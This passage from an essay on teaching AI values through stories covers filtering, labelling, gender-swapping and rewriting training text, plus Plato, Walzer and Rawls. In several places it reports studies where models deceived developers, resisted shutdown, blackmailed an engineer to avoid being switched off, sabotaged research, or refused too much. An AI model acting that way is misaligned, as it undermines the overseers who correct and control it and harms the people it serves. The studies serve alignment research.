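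Filtering works well for some purposes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing texts related to biological threats left models without that knowledge, even after attempts to train it back in. Filtering did not give the same lasting protection against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. One plausible reason is that a model can't easily work out a laboratory technique missing from its training data, but needs no special knowledge to write something cruel.

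Filtering a training corpus can improve a model's results on one test and worsen them on another. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from a corpus, including science fiction about evil machines, by dropping 9.3% of the documents. They then gave models thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. The model trained on the full corpus chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. But on a separate personality test, the filtered model scored higher for traits such as psychopathy. Its answers were closer to random guessing, and Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave.

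Data that has passed a safety screen can still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026.

### Judging the acts in a story

A developer who keeps the wicked acts can have people label them, so that a learner doesn't have to infer from the plot which acts are approved of. *Moral Stories* (2020) describes a collection of short narratives designed for this. For each one, a crowdworker starts from a norm, such as leaving a tip, and invents an everyday situation in which someone can follow or break it. The crowdworker also states an aim for the character without mentioning the norm, such as paying for a meal, then writes a moral action, an immoral action and a consequence for each.

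The instructions require that the character can reasonably achieve the aim by either action. The diner pays for the meal whether or not she leaves a tip, so a learner can't tell which action is right by checking which one succeeds. Anansi's tales lack this safeguard because they show only the trick that works. The instructions also ask for everyday situations, which offsets the storyteller's usual tendency to choose robberies.

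The consequences are less lifelike, because each has to reflect whether the action followed the norm. For example, a waiter might thank a diner who tips and go home short of money after serving one who doesn't. In life, many wrongs have no visible consequence, so a learner that relied on the endings couldn't tell that a theft was wrong if the thief got away with it.

Delphi, the system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), learned from a much larger set of labels, 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers about everyday situations. It answers descriptions of conduct with verdicts such as "it's wrong" or "it's rude". On judgements it had not seen, Delphi gave the crowdworkers' answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading model of the period that had not had this training.

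Labels of this kind come much closer to injunctive norms than Quixote's scripts do, because people state what they approve of. But Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that the method makes the annotators' views the standard of right and wrong. The Delphi paper invites this objection because it describes Delphi as a descriptive model that predicts people's judgements, but also calls the training data a "moral textbook" and counts a prediction as correct when it matches the annotators' judgement. If 70% of the annotators would blame a mother for working in another city, a perfectly accurate Delphi would predict that she is to blame. Labelling therefore corrects a story that misrepresents what people think, but it does not remove an unwanted norm that the annotators hold.

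It also matters who the annotators are and how much they agree. The two students in Stranisci and colleagues' study disagreed about 15% of the time, even though they had the same education and the easier question of whether to delete a sentence.

### Warnings inside the text

Labels can also go into the training text, so that a model reads the harmful passage together with a warning. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at about 5% of positions in every document they considered unsafe. To avoid harmful text when the trained model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the marker.

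Together with the rewritten material described below, the markers reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8% after the mathematics training. Compliance was about 30% when the researchers started from ordinary pretraining and introduced the markers only during fine-tuning. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness because the model refuses too much, but the section on the relevant test reports no such loss.

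A simpler version attaches a toxicity score or a short description to each text, and the user then asks for text with a low score. Li and colleagues tested two variants, and toxicity fell from 41 to about 20 on one set of prompts but only from 31 to between 28 and 30 on another. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) mentions another variant that inserts written safety judgements between passages.

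Marking prejudiced passages seems to suit literature better than deleting them, because an old novel can then stay in the corpus with its prejudices flagged. But the markers in these studies mean only "unsafe". A useful note on *Huckleberry Finn* would have to say that Huck is wrong when he blames himself on the raft, and someone would have to decide what to write about the ending.

### Swapping the prince and the princess

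The simplest way to rewrite the stories is to swap the characters' sexes and train on both versions, which removes any difference in how often men and women do something. In Zhou and colleagues' tales, 223 of 4,405 male characters marry and 195 of 2,125 female ones. Adding a swapped copy of every tale gives 418 marriages (223 + 195) among 6,530 characters of each sex, so the odds ratio is exactly 1. The same is true of hunting, baking and every other event, and nobody has to list the stereotypes first.

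In practice, gender swaps go wrong. Chance, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, tried three methods on 278 fairy tales: a dictionary of word pairs, a rewrite by the language model GPT-3.5, and a dictionary that GPT-3.5 filled in as it went along. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the tales, it sometimes left "father" unchanged and treated "angel" and "demon" as a female and a male word. In one tale, the original hero goes to war, but the model changed the plot so that the heroine who replaced him did not go, which restored the stereotype the swap was supposed to remove.

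The researchers tested how well smaller models answered questions about the tales. A model trained on the originals scored 65.3 on the original texts and between 62.7 and 64.4 on the swapped ones. Training on swapped tales raised the scores on swapped texts by less than one point, and the overall gains were not statistically significant. Reading comprehension is also an indirect test of stereotypes, since a model can correctly answer questions about a warrior queen and still predict that the next warrior will be a man.

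In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on bias more directly. They took a partly trained model and repeated the next stretch of its training with the pronouns swapped in documents that mentioned certain professions. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the pronouns. The swaps reduced the model's tendency to handle "he" and "she" better when they matched a job's stereotype, but did not eliminate it. Some of the bias evidently comes from text that a search for professions and pronouns doesn't find.

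Swapping corrects misstatements, such as a town with too few women, but it also erases accurate depictions of inequality. In the Chinese legend of Mulan, a daughter disguises herself as a man to take her father's place in the army. After a swap, a son disguises himself as a woman to take his mother's place, so the disguise no longer has a reason. A learner trained on equal numbers of both versions would have no evidence that the society had ever barred women from fighting.

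### Turning an atrocity into a lesson

More ambitious rewriting keeps the subject but changes how the text treats it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites toxic passages while trying to preserve their meaning. Models trained on the rewritten text were much less toxic but wrote slightly worse. Maini and colleagues went further, using a language model to turn unsafe web pages into explanations, classroom lectures and conversations. For the worst pages, the model wrote dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

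| Training text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |

Each addition helped, so models seem to benefit from reading about wrongdoing when the text makes clear that it is wrong. Maini and colleagues compare this to how children learn in a classroom about violence and injustice.

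One of their examples shows how rewriting can remove evidence about norms. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that "some people in our country did very hurtful things to others". The published part of the conversation doesn't mention Duluth, the date or the souvenirs. The souvenirs were the most informative detail for a learner of norms, because people don't usually buy mementos of something they are ashamed of. The original was evidence that many white Americans approved of lynching or at least tolerated it. The rewrite attributes lynching to a lack of understanding and respect, which is what a parent today might say to a small child.

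This is a reasonable trade if the aim is a model that won't help anyone commit violence, but a bad one if the model also has to give an accurate account of what people in 1920 believed. A developer who wants both would have to keep the original somewhere in the corpus.

### Stories written to order

Developers can also commission new stories instead of using existing ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. In one scenario, an AI learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The researchers think the model treated such prompts as the opening of a drama and used what it had learned about AIs from text, much of it science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other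 than Claude.

They therefore had language models write about 12,000 stories in which an AI behaves according to Claude's constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. None was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The narration describes what the AI thinks and feels, for example as it sets a boundary or deals with self-criticism. Adding the stories to other documents about the constitution reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of documents and stories together, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

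The reasons given in a text seem to matter more than the conduct it describes. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, misconduct fell to about 3%. This supports the earlier point about the dragon's iron-free dinner table, that a learner needs the reason as well as the rule. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what made the stories work. They believe the emphasis on psychological health was important, but say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

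Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction. They first added millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AIs face dilemmas and choose well. The model's bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. Its scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. Most of these documents were dense, article-style descriptions. They also tried 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The stories improved the model's choices far less.

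They suggest that most of a novel describes scenery, plot and other people, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson about loyalty on a raft to a decision about its own shutdown. The articles also resembled the test questions more than the stories did. The two results are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues used larger models and stories that spell out the character's reasoning. Neither result is encouraging for Riedl's hope that ordinary fiction would be enough, because the texts that worked best were the least like novels.

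Studies also disagree about when to add such texts. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) favours starting within the first fifth of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After the models were later trained as assistants, those given the documents only at the end made bad choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% for those given them throughout.

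#### How little it takes to undo them

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues found that documents about the values behind a model's conduct can influence what it learns from later examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this and tested its limits. In its experiments, models choose crews for trading ships, either by price or by a charter of seven rules. One model trained first on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required, so the examples were consistent with either motive. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

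The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The model followed the charter 13% of the time after this change. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the rules and a preference for following them over making a profit, about as often as before. Under the definitions used for the pharmacy robot, the model had stopped holding the value while still knowing it.

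The documents also had a limited effect on rules that no later example demonstrated, raising compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones they tested. But their result resembles the one in *Story Imprinting*, where 100 stories out of 6,000 were enough to teach an assistant sabotage. In both cases, a few examples that clearly favoured one behaviour outweighed much more text that left the question open or only described the right answer.

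### Whose values a commissioned story carries

Quixote's stories were also commissioned, but the researchers specified only the situation and the characters. The crowdworkers decided what people do at a pharmacy, so they could have told the researchers something new. The writers for *Moral Stories* had less freedom because they were given a norm to illustrate. A machine made up the plots of the stories for Claude, using values from the constitution.

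The method works for whatever value its user picks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses machine-written documents to teach models compassion for animals, a minority cause in many of the societies whose text the models learned from. A meat company could commission documents that teach the opposite. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad aims could use such techniques.

Some of the wider culture still gets in through the model that writes the stories, because it learned to write from other people's texts. For example, the model kept the heroine out of the war without being told to. But this is a poor substitute for a culture's own stories, because the influences that get in are mostly ones the commissioner failed to notice, and they come from a model whose morals varied less than people's in Wu and Piper's study.

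Commissioned stories can therefore be good for teaching values that someone has already chosen, but they can't supply the values that nobody has managed to write down, which is what Riedl and Harrison originally wanted from stories. If one of the 12,000 stories had shown an AI acting on a principle missing from the constitution, the developers would presumably have treated the story as a mistake.

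## Where the standard for sorting the stories comes from

The idea of giving a learner only approved stories goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates plans the education of the guardians of an imaginary city. He wants to censor the storytellers because small children form lasting impressions and can't tell an allegory from a plain account. Mothers and nurses will tell the approved tales, and the city will reject most of the others.

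One of the first stories Socrates removes is Hesiod's tale of Cronos, who takes revenge on his father Uranus. A young man who heard it might punish his own father without limit and say that he was only following the greatest of the gods. Socrates would keep the tale from the young even if it were true, so he is doing more than correcting a mistake about the gods.

His standard comes from outside the tales. The founders of a city needn't write stories, he says, but they must know the patterns that storytellers have to follow. He derives one pattern from the premise that a god is good. Nothing good does harm, and what does no harm causes no evil, so the gods cause only good things. He therefore rejects Homer's lines about Zeus handing out good and bad fortune from two urns. A poet may describe the gods punishing people only if he adds that the punishment did them good. In Book III he also rejects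 tales that make death frightening, because guardians have to be brave.

A developer who wants a machine to learn a culture's values without its biases also needs a standard. This leads to the main philosophical objection to Riedl and Harrison's proposal:

1. A culture's stories contain values worth teaching, but also things that nobody should teach a machine, such as contempt for foreigners.
2. Keeping the values and dropping the rest requires a standard.
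3. The standard comes either from the stories or from somewhere else.
4. If it comes from the stories, it has their faults.
5. If it comes from somewhere else, the stories are not the source of the values that matter.

If all five claims are true, the machine either takes on the stories' faults or gets the values that matter from another source.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, find the same dilemma in any system that learns values by observing people. People cheat, and whole societies have practised slavery, so a system that copies everything will copy these too. If the trainers hide bad conduct from it, its norms come from the trainers' principles. For example, a robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. It behaved well because its designers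 had picked a polite crowd. Kim and colleagues consider it reasonable to select behaviour this way, provided that the trainers state and defend their principles.

Defenders of learning from stories can answer the objection by arguing that faulty stories may still contain a sound standard, that stories are still very useful even if the standard comes from outside them, or that the stories have no faults to remove.

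### Criticism from within

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher, compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, Walzer (1985) argues that moral critics work in much the same way, using principles their society already professes.

Following Marx, Walzer explains why such principles are nearly always available. A ruling group can't justify its power just by having it. Its writers have to claim that its rule serves everyone, and critics can then hold the rulers to that claim. The French revolutionaries mostly meant equality before the law and careers open to talent, but the word "equality" could mean more, and later radicals used it to condemn capitalism. Walzer thinks that moral progress, where we can recognise it, comes less from new principles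 than from applying old ones to people they used to exclude.

Suppose a culture's stories about pharmacies present waiting in line as good because nobody's time matters more than anyone else's. Pharmacists in the same stories serve foreigners last, and no character objects. A learner could notice the conflict and conclude that foreigners should wait no longer than anyone else, correcting a prejudice with a value from the same stories.

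The philosopher John Rawls described a method for this kind of correction, called *reflective equilibrium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it starts from *considered judgments*, which people make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. They then look for principles that would explain these judgments, and revise the judgments and principles in light of each other until they agree, giving neither automatic priority.

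But a conflict between beliefs can be resolved in more than one way. Suppose 300 stories support the belief that everyone's time counts equally, 500 that foreigners are people like any others, and 700 that locals should be served first. These three beliefs conflict, and a learner that restored consistency by dropping the least common one would drop the first, which is a principle of fairness. People have also resolved conflicts by rejecting fairness. In 1848, the American senator John C. Calhoun, who defended slavery, said there was not a word of truth in the proposition that all men are born free and equal.

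Rawls suggested setting aside judgments in which we have little confidence, but this can make biases harder to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who still feels some attraction to equality, but without much confidence. Setting aside the hesitant judgments would remove the ones most likely to change that person's mind. A learning system that discards rare patterns as noise could also lose the views of reformers, who are usually a minority at first.

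Rawls's preferred version, *wide* reflective equilibrium, requires people not only to make their existing opinions agree but also to consider other principles, the arguments for and against them, and scientific findings. This makes prejudices less likely to survive. But a learner that has only one culture's stories has only the arguments those stories contain. If developers add philosophy and science, part of the standard comes from outside the stories.

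Walzer would not accept the view in the 700 stories just because of their number. He says that the best interpretation of a morality, like the best reading of a poem, is not the sum of everyone's answers, and may be one that nobody has offered before. The people who share the morality judge whether an interpretation is convincing, and they can change their minds. This is a plausible account of how people in a society argue about their morality, but it relies on living people to judge the interpretations.

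### Making a model agree with itself

Some researchers have connected this method with language models. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares pretraining text to a person's first, unexamined judgments. It compares human feedback during later training to the filter that turns those judgments into considered ones. In this comparison, the filter comes from outside the original text, in people's judgments of the model's answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that making a model's answers more coherent tends to make them more accurate.

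Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested a version that uses no human labels. They took four models that had only been through pretraining and had them label moral statements true or false. A search procedure starts with a few random labels, then adds and changes labels to raise this score:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,\,y_{-i})\;-\;\text{penalty for contradictions}$$

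Here x_i is a statement, y_i is its label, and y_{-i} is all the other statements with their labels. The probability p is high when the model assigns a high probability to this label given the others. The procedure therefore looks for labels that are consistent with one another according to the model. On everyday moral questions, these labels matched crowdworkers' judgments at least 81% of the time for every model.

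The researchers then tested for prejudice with 8,094 statements, each pairing one of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with one of 213 groups of people, such as that women have the right to equal pay. The pretrained models failed to affirm the right in 11.97% of cases, and versions trained for conversation failed in 9.85%. With the search procedure, failures fell to 4.1%.

The test is weak evidence for what looks like criticism from within, because the correct answer to every statement is "true", so a program that always answered "true" would score perfectly. The pretrained models already gave that answer about 88% of the time, and a procedure that favours labels that predict one another could improve the score just by making the answers more uniform. If a model had usually given hostile answers, the procedure might have made it give them more consistently.

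Some of the failures may not be prejudice either. A model that rejects the statement about equal pay could be describing a country where women lack that right. All the models did better when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right".

The standard for bias also came from outside the procedure, since the researchers chose the Universal Declaration. Modern models were presumably trained on the declaration and a great deal of argument about it, so models trained on old text would be a harder test. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), for example, describes a classical Chinese model that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Talkie, the pre-1930 model, gave answers that supported equality only in the abstract. Making its verdicts coherent might mean extending equality to particular groups, as Walzer would hope, or abandoning it, as Calhoun did.

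### The two messages of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*

A learner would have to keep one message of Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) and reject another. Stowe wrote the novel to protest the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850, and according to Reynolds's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, it greatly strengthened the antislavery movement in the North. But many of its enslaved characters fit stereotypes of the time, including the contented slave and the "mammy". According to the American Battlefield Trust's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which lists both, many civil rights leaders criticised the novel for reinforcing such images.

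A learner could easily tell the message that slavery is wrong from the message about what black people are like, because their subjects differ. It would have a harder time finding a reason in the novel to accept only the first. Baldwin (1949), in *Everybody's Protest Novel*, takes Miss Ophelia, a visitor from the North, to be speaking for Stowe when she tells her slave-owning cousin that he ought to be ashamed. But the narrator also speaks for Stowe when she praises Africans for their "lowly docility of heart". Stowe endorses both messages, so a learner that adopted whatever she endorses would adopt both.

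The messages also depend on each other. Tom forgives the people who condemn him to death. Stowe meant this to make him Christlike, and it is part of her case against slavery. Many later readers saw a slave who gives in to his owner, and "Uncle Tom" became an insult. An editor who cut Tom's meekness to remove the stereotype would also weaken Stowe's case.

Stowe's belief that Tom's soul was worth as much as his owner's doesn't by itself correct the stereotype, because people of equal worth can still differ in character, and she regarded docility as a virtue. To see that the picture is false, a reader needs to know more about the people it portrays. Some of that knowledge was available in other books. Frederick Douglass described in his 1845 autobiography how he fought a man who tried to whip him. According to Virginia Memory's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Stowe herself drew on the life story of Josiah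 Henson, who had escaped from slavery.

A learner with all these books could therefore correct some of Stowe's mistakes without an outside standard. This supports Walzer, though such correction works best for false statements about people, which other testimony can contradict. Objections to the novel's values are harder to use. Yothers (2023) notes in *The Eclipse of Uncle Tom's Cabin* that both Southern segregationists and African Americans criticised the novel's racial politics in the early twentieth century. A learner that counted complaints would find that the novel was controversial, but would still have to decide which critics were right.

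### Using stories as evidence

Developers could instead accept that the standard comes from elsewhere and use stories to find out what people care about. Suppose a pharmacy decides that its robot must not humiliate customers. To follow this rule, the robot needs information about what people find humiliating, such as having their prescription read out in front of the queue, and novels contain a lot of it. Even prejudiced stories would help, because they show what kinds of contempt a foreign customer may have met before.

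Kim and colleagues propose a similar division. Ethical principles set conditions that an action must meet, and observation shows whether it does. For instance, a robot can't apply a principle against deceiving people unless it knows what its listeners will believe. Listeners in some places would take "come to dinner any time" as an invitation, while those in other places would know that it isn't one.

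This weakens the objection's fifth claim, that if the standard comes from outside the stories, they are not the source of the values that matter. The claim conflates the content of a value with the reason for acting on it. Stories can provide much of the content even if the reason has to come from somewhere else.

The standard for sorting the stories has to come from outside them because of David Hume's argument about "is" and "ought". As *The Specification Trap* (2025) summarises it, factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. A storyteller may write "you ought to wait your turn", but the fact that he wrote it does not entail that a robot ought to wait. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that machines ought to do what storytellers approve of. Kim and colleagues reject a similar premise about copying human values in general, because societies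 have approved of slavery and racism.

Hume's point is about justification and doesn't prevent training from working. A reward can get a robot to wait in line without any argument that it should, and parents teach small children to wait much the same way. His point matters when somebody asks whether the robot has learned the right thing.

Using a separate standard to sort the stories leaves the hardest part undone, which is choosing that standard. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the questions of which moral expert a machine should learn from and whether the data should include the conduct of sociopaths. Collecting more data can't settle either question. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that we have little choice but to rely on human judgment, because moral principles can't be derived from morally neutral facts. The people who judge also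 grew up with stories, so even an outside standard is not wholly independent of stories.

Another objection is practical. If people have to make the decisions elsewhere, they could again leave things out, which is the problem that led Riedl and Harrison to use stories. General rules reduce this problem, since "don't humiliate customers" covers many cases that nobody has listed. But somebody still has to decide how much humiliation matters compared with speed or safety, and the comic-trained agents in the post office failed at this kind of weighing.

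### If there is no standard beyond the culture

A relativist would say that the stories have no moral faults to remove. If right and wrong exist only by the standards of some culture, a developer who calls another culture's stories biased is just expressing a disagreement. The developer could still correct stories that misreport how many wives have jobs, because this relativism applies only to values. But a story that accurately conveys a norm would need no correction for use in the society that holds that norm.

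This view has some appeal, because outsiders often condemn what they don't understand. Walzer compares a critic who relies only on outside principles to an imperial judge in a colony. He also points out that the idea of choosing a career makes little sense in a society where children inherit their parents' work, and he sees no reason to think people there are morally ignorant.

Relativism requires a culture to have a standard of its own, and someone has to say what it is. Josiah Henson and the man who owned him lived in the same society. If "the culture's own standard" means the majority's view, or the view of those who wrote most of the books, Henson was wrong about slavery by definition until enough people agreed with him. If it means whatever the culture's members would conclude after arguing it out, nobody can find it just by reading the stories, and the relativist has moved closer to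 Walzer's position.

The written record is partial and unevenly preserved, as Yakura and colleagues warn, which makes this harder. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and few people who were enslaved ever published anything. Calling the values learned from this record "their values" would let the people who silenced them decide what those values were.

A relativist developer also needs a rule for what to build. "Each machine should follow the norms of the society it serves" is itself a claim about what developers everywhere should do, and it conflicts with some societies' stories. It also doesn't determine which norms a robot should follow when it serves customers from several societies at once.

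One can reject relativism without believing that there is a single correct way to live. Walzer thinks that nearly every society prohibits murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty, at least in some form. He compares a morality made up only of what strangers could agree on to a hotel room, which gives shelter but isn't a home. A developer could use such prohibitions as a minimum and let societies differ beyond it. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that two people may reflect carefully and reach different conclusions that are equally justified. Even if two societies' ways of mourning are both good, it doesn't follow that slavery is acceptable wherever a society approves of it.

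The minimum would not settle most cases that worry developers. For example, a rule that mothers should stay at home violates none of the four prohibitions on an ordinary reading. Someone would have to argue that the rule is unjust, and the people who live under it would have to take part in that argument.

### A child who hears the same tales

Children hear many stories and most grow up reasonably decent, so one might expect a machine to learn values from stories too. The comparison holds in one respect, since children don't begin with an independent standard for judging stories either. Parents reward conduct that they already consider right, as Kim and colleagues point out, and the parents got their standards from other people. Stories still seem to teach children something of value, so needing a standard from elsewhere doesn't mean that stories teach nothing.

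But children learn from much more than stories. If a boy pushes ahead of his sister because a prince in a tale pushed past everybody, she will complain and may push back, and his father may tell him to apologise. He also knows from being pushed himself that it hurts. A machine that only reads about pushing has none of this, unless people provide something like it in later training.

Parents and friends can also help a child reject a story's false picture of people. A girl who reads that girls are timid can compare the story with herself and her classmates. A child's wider upbringing is less help in recognizing an injustice that everyone around her accepts. The young Mark Twain had parents, schoolmates and a preacher, and still saw nothing wrong with slavery.

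The comparison fits a language model that people correct after pretraining better than a system that learns from stories alone. The people who correct the model play the role of parents, and they deserve much of the credit or blame for how it turns out. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of their 1913 model at this stage, but developers of ordinary assistants rely on that influence.

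Even so, a developer has more influence than any parent. Families raise children differently, and those children later argue with each other and with their parents. Some become the critics Walzer describes. A company may give the same model to millions of people, and if its trainers misjudge what to keep from the stories, every copy will have the resulting flaws.
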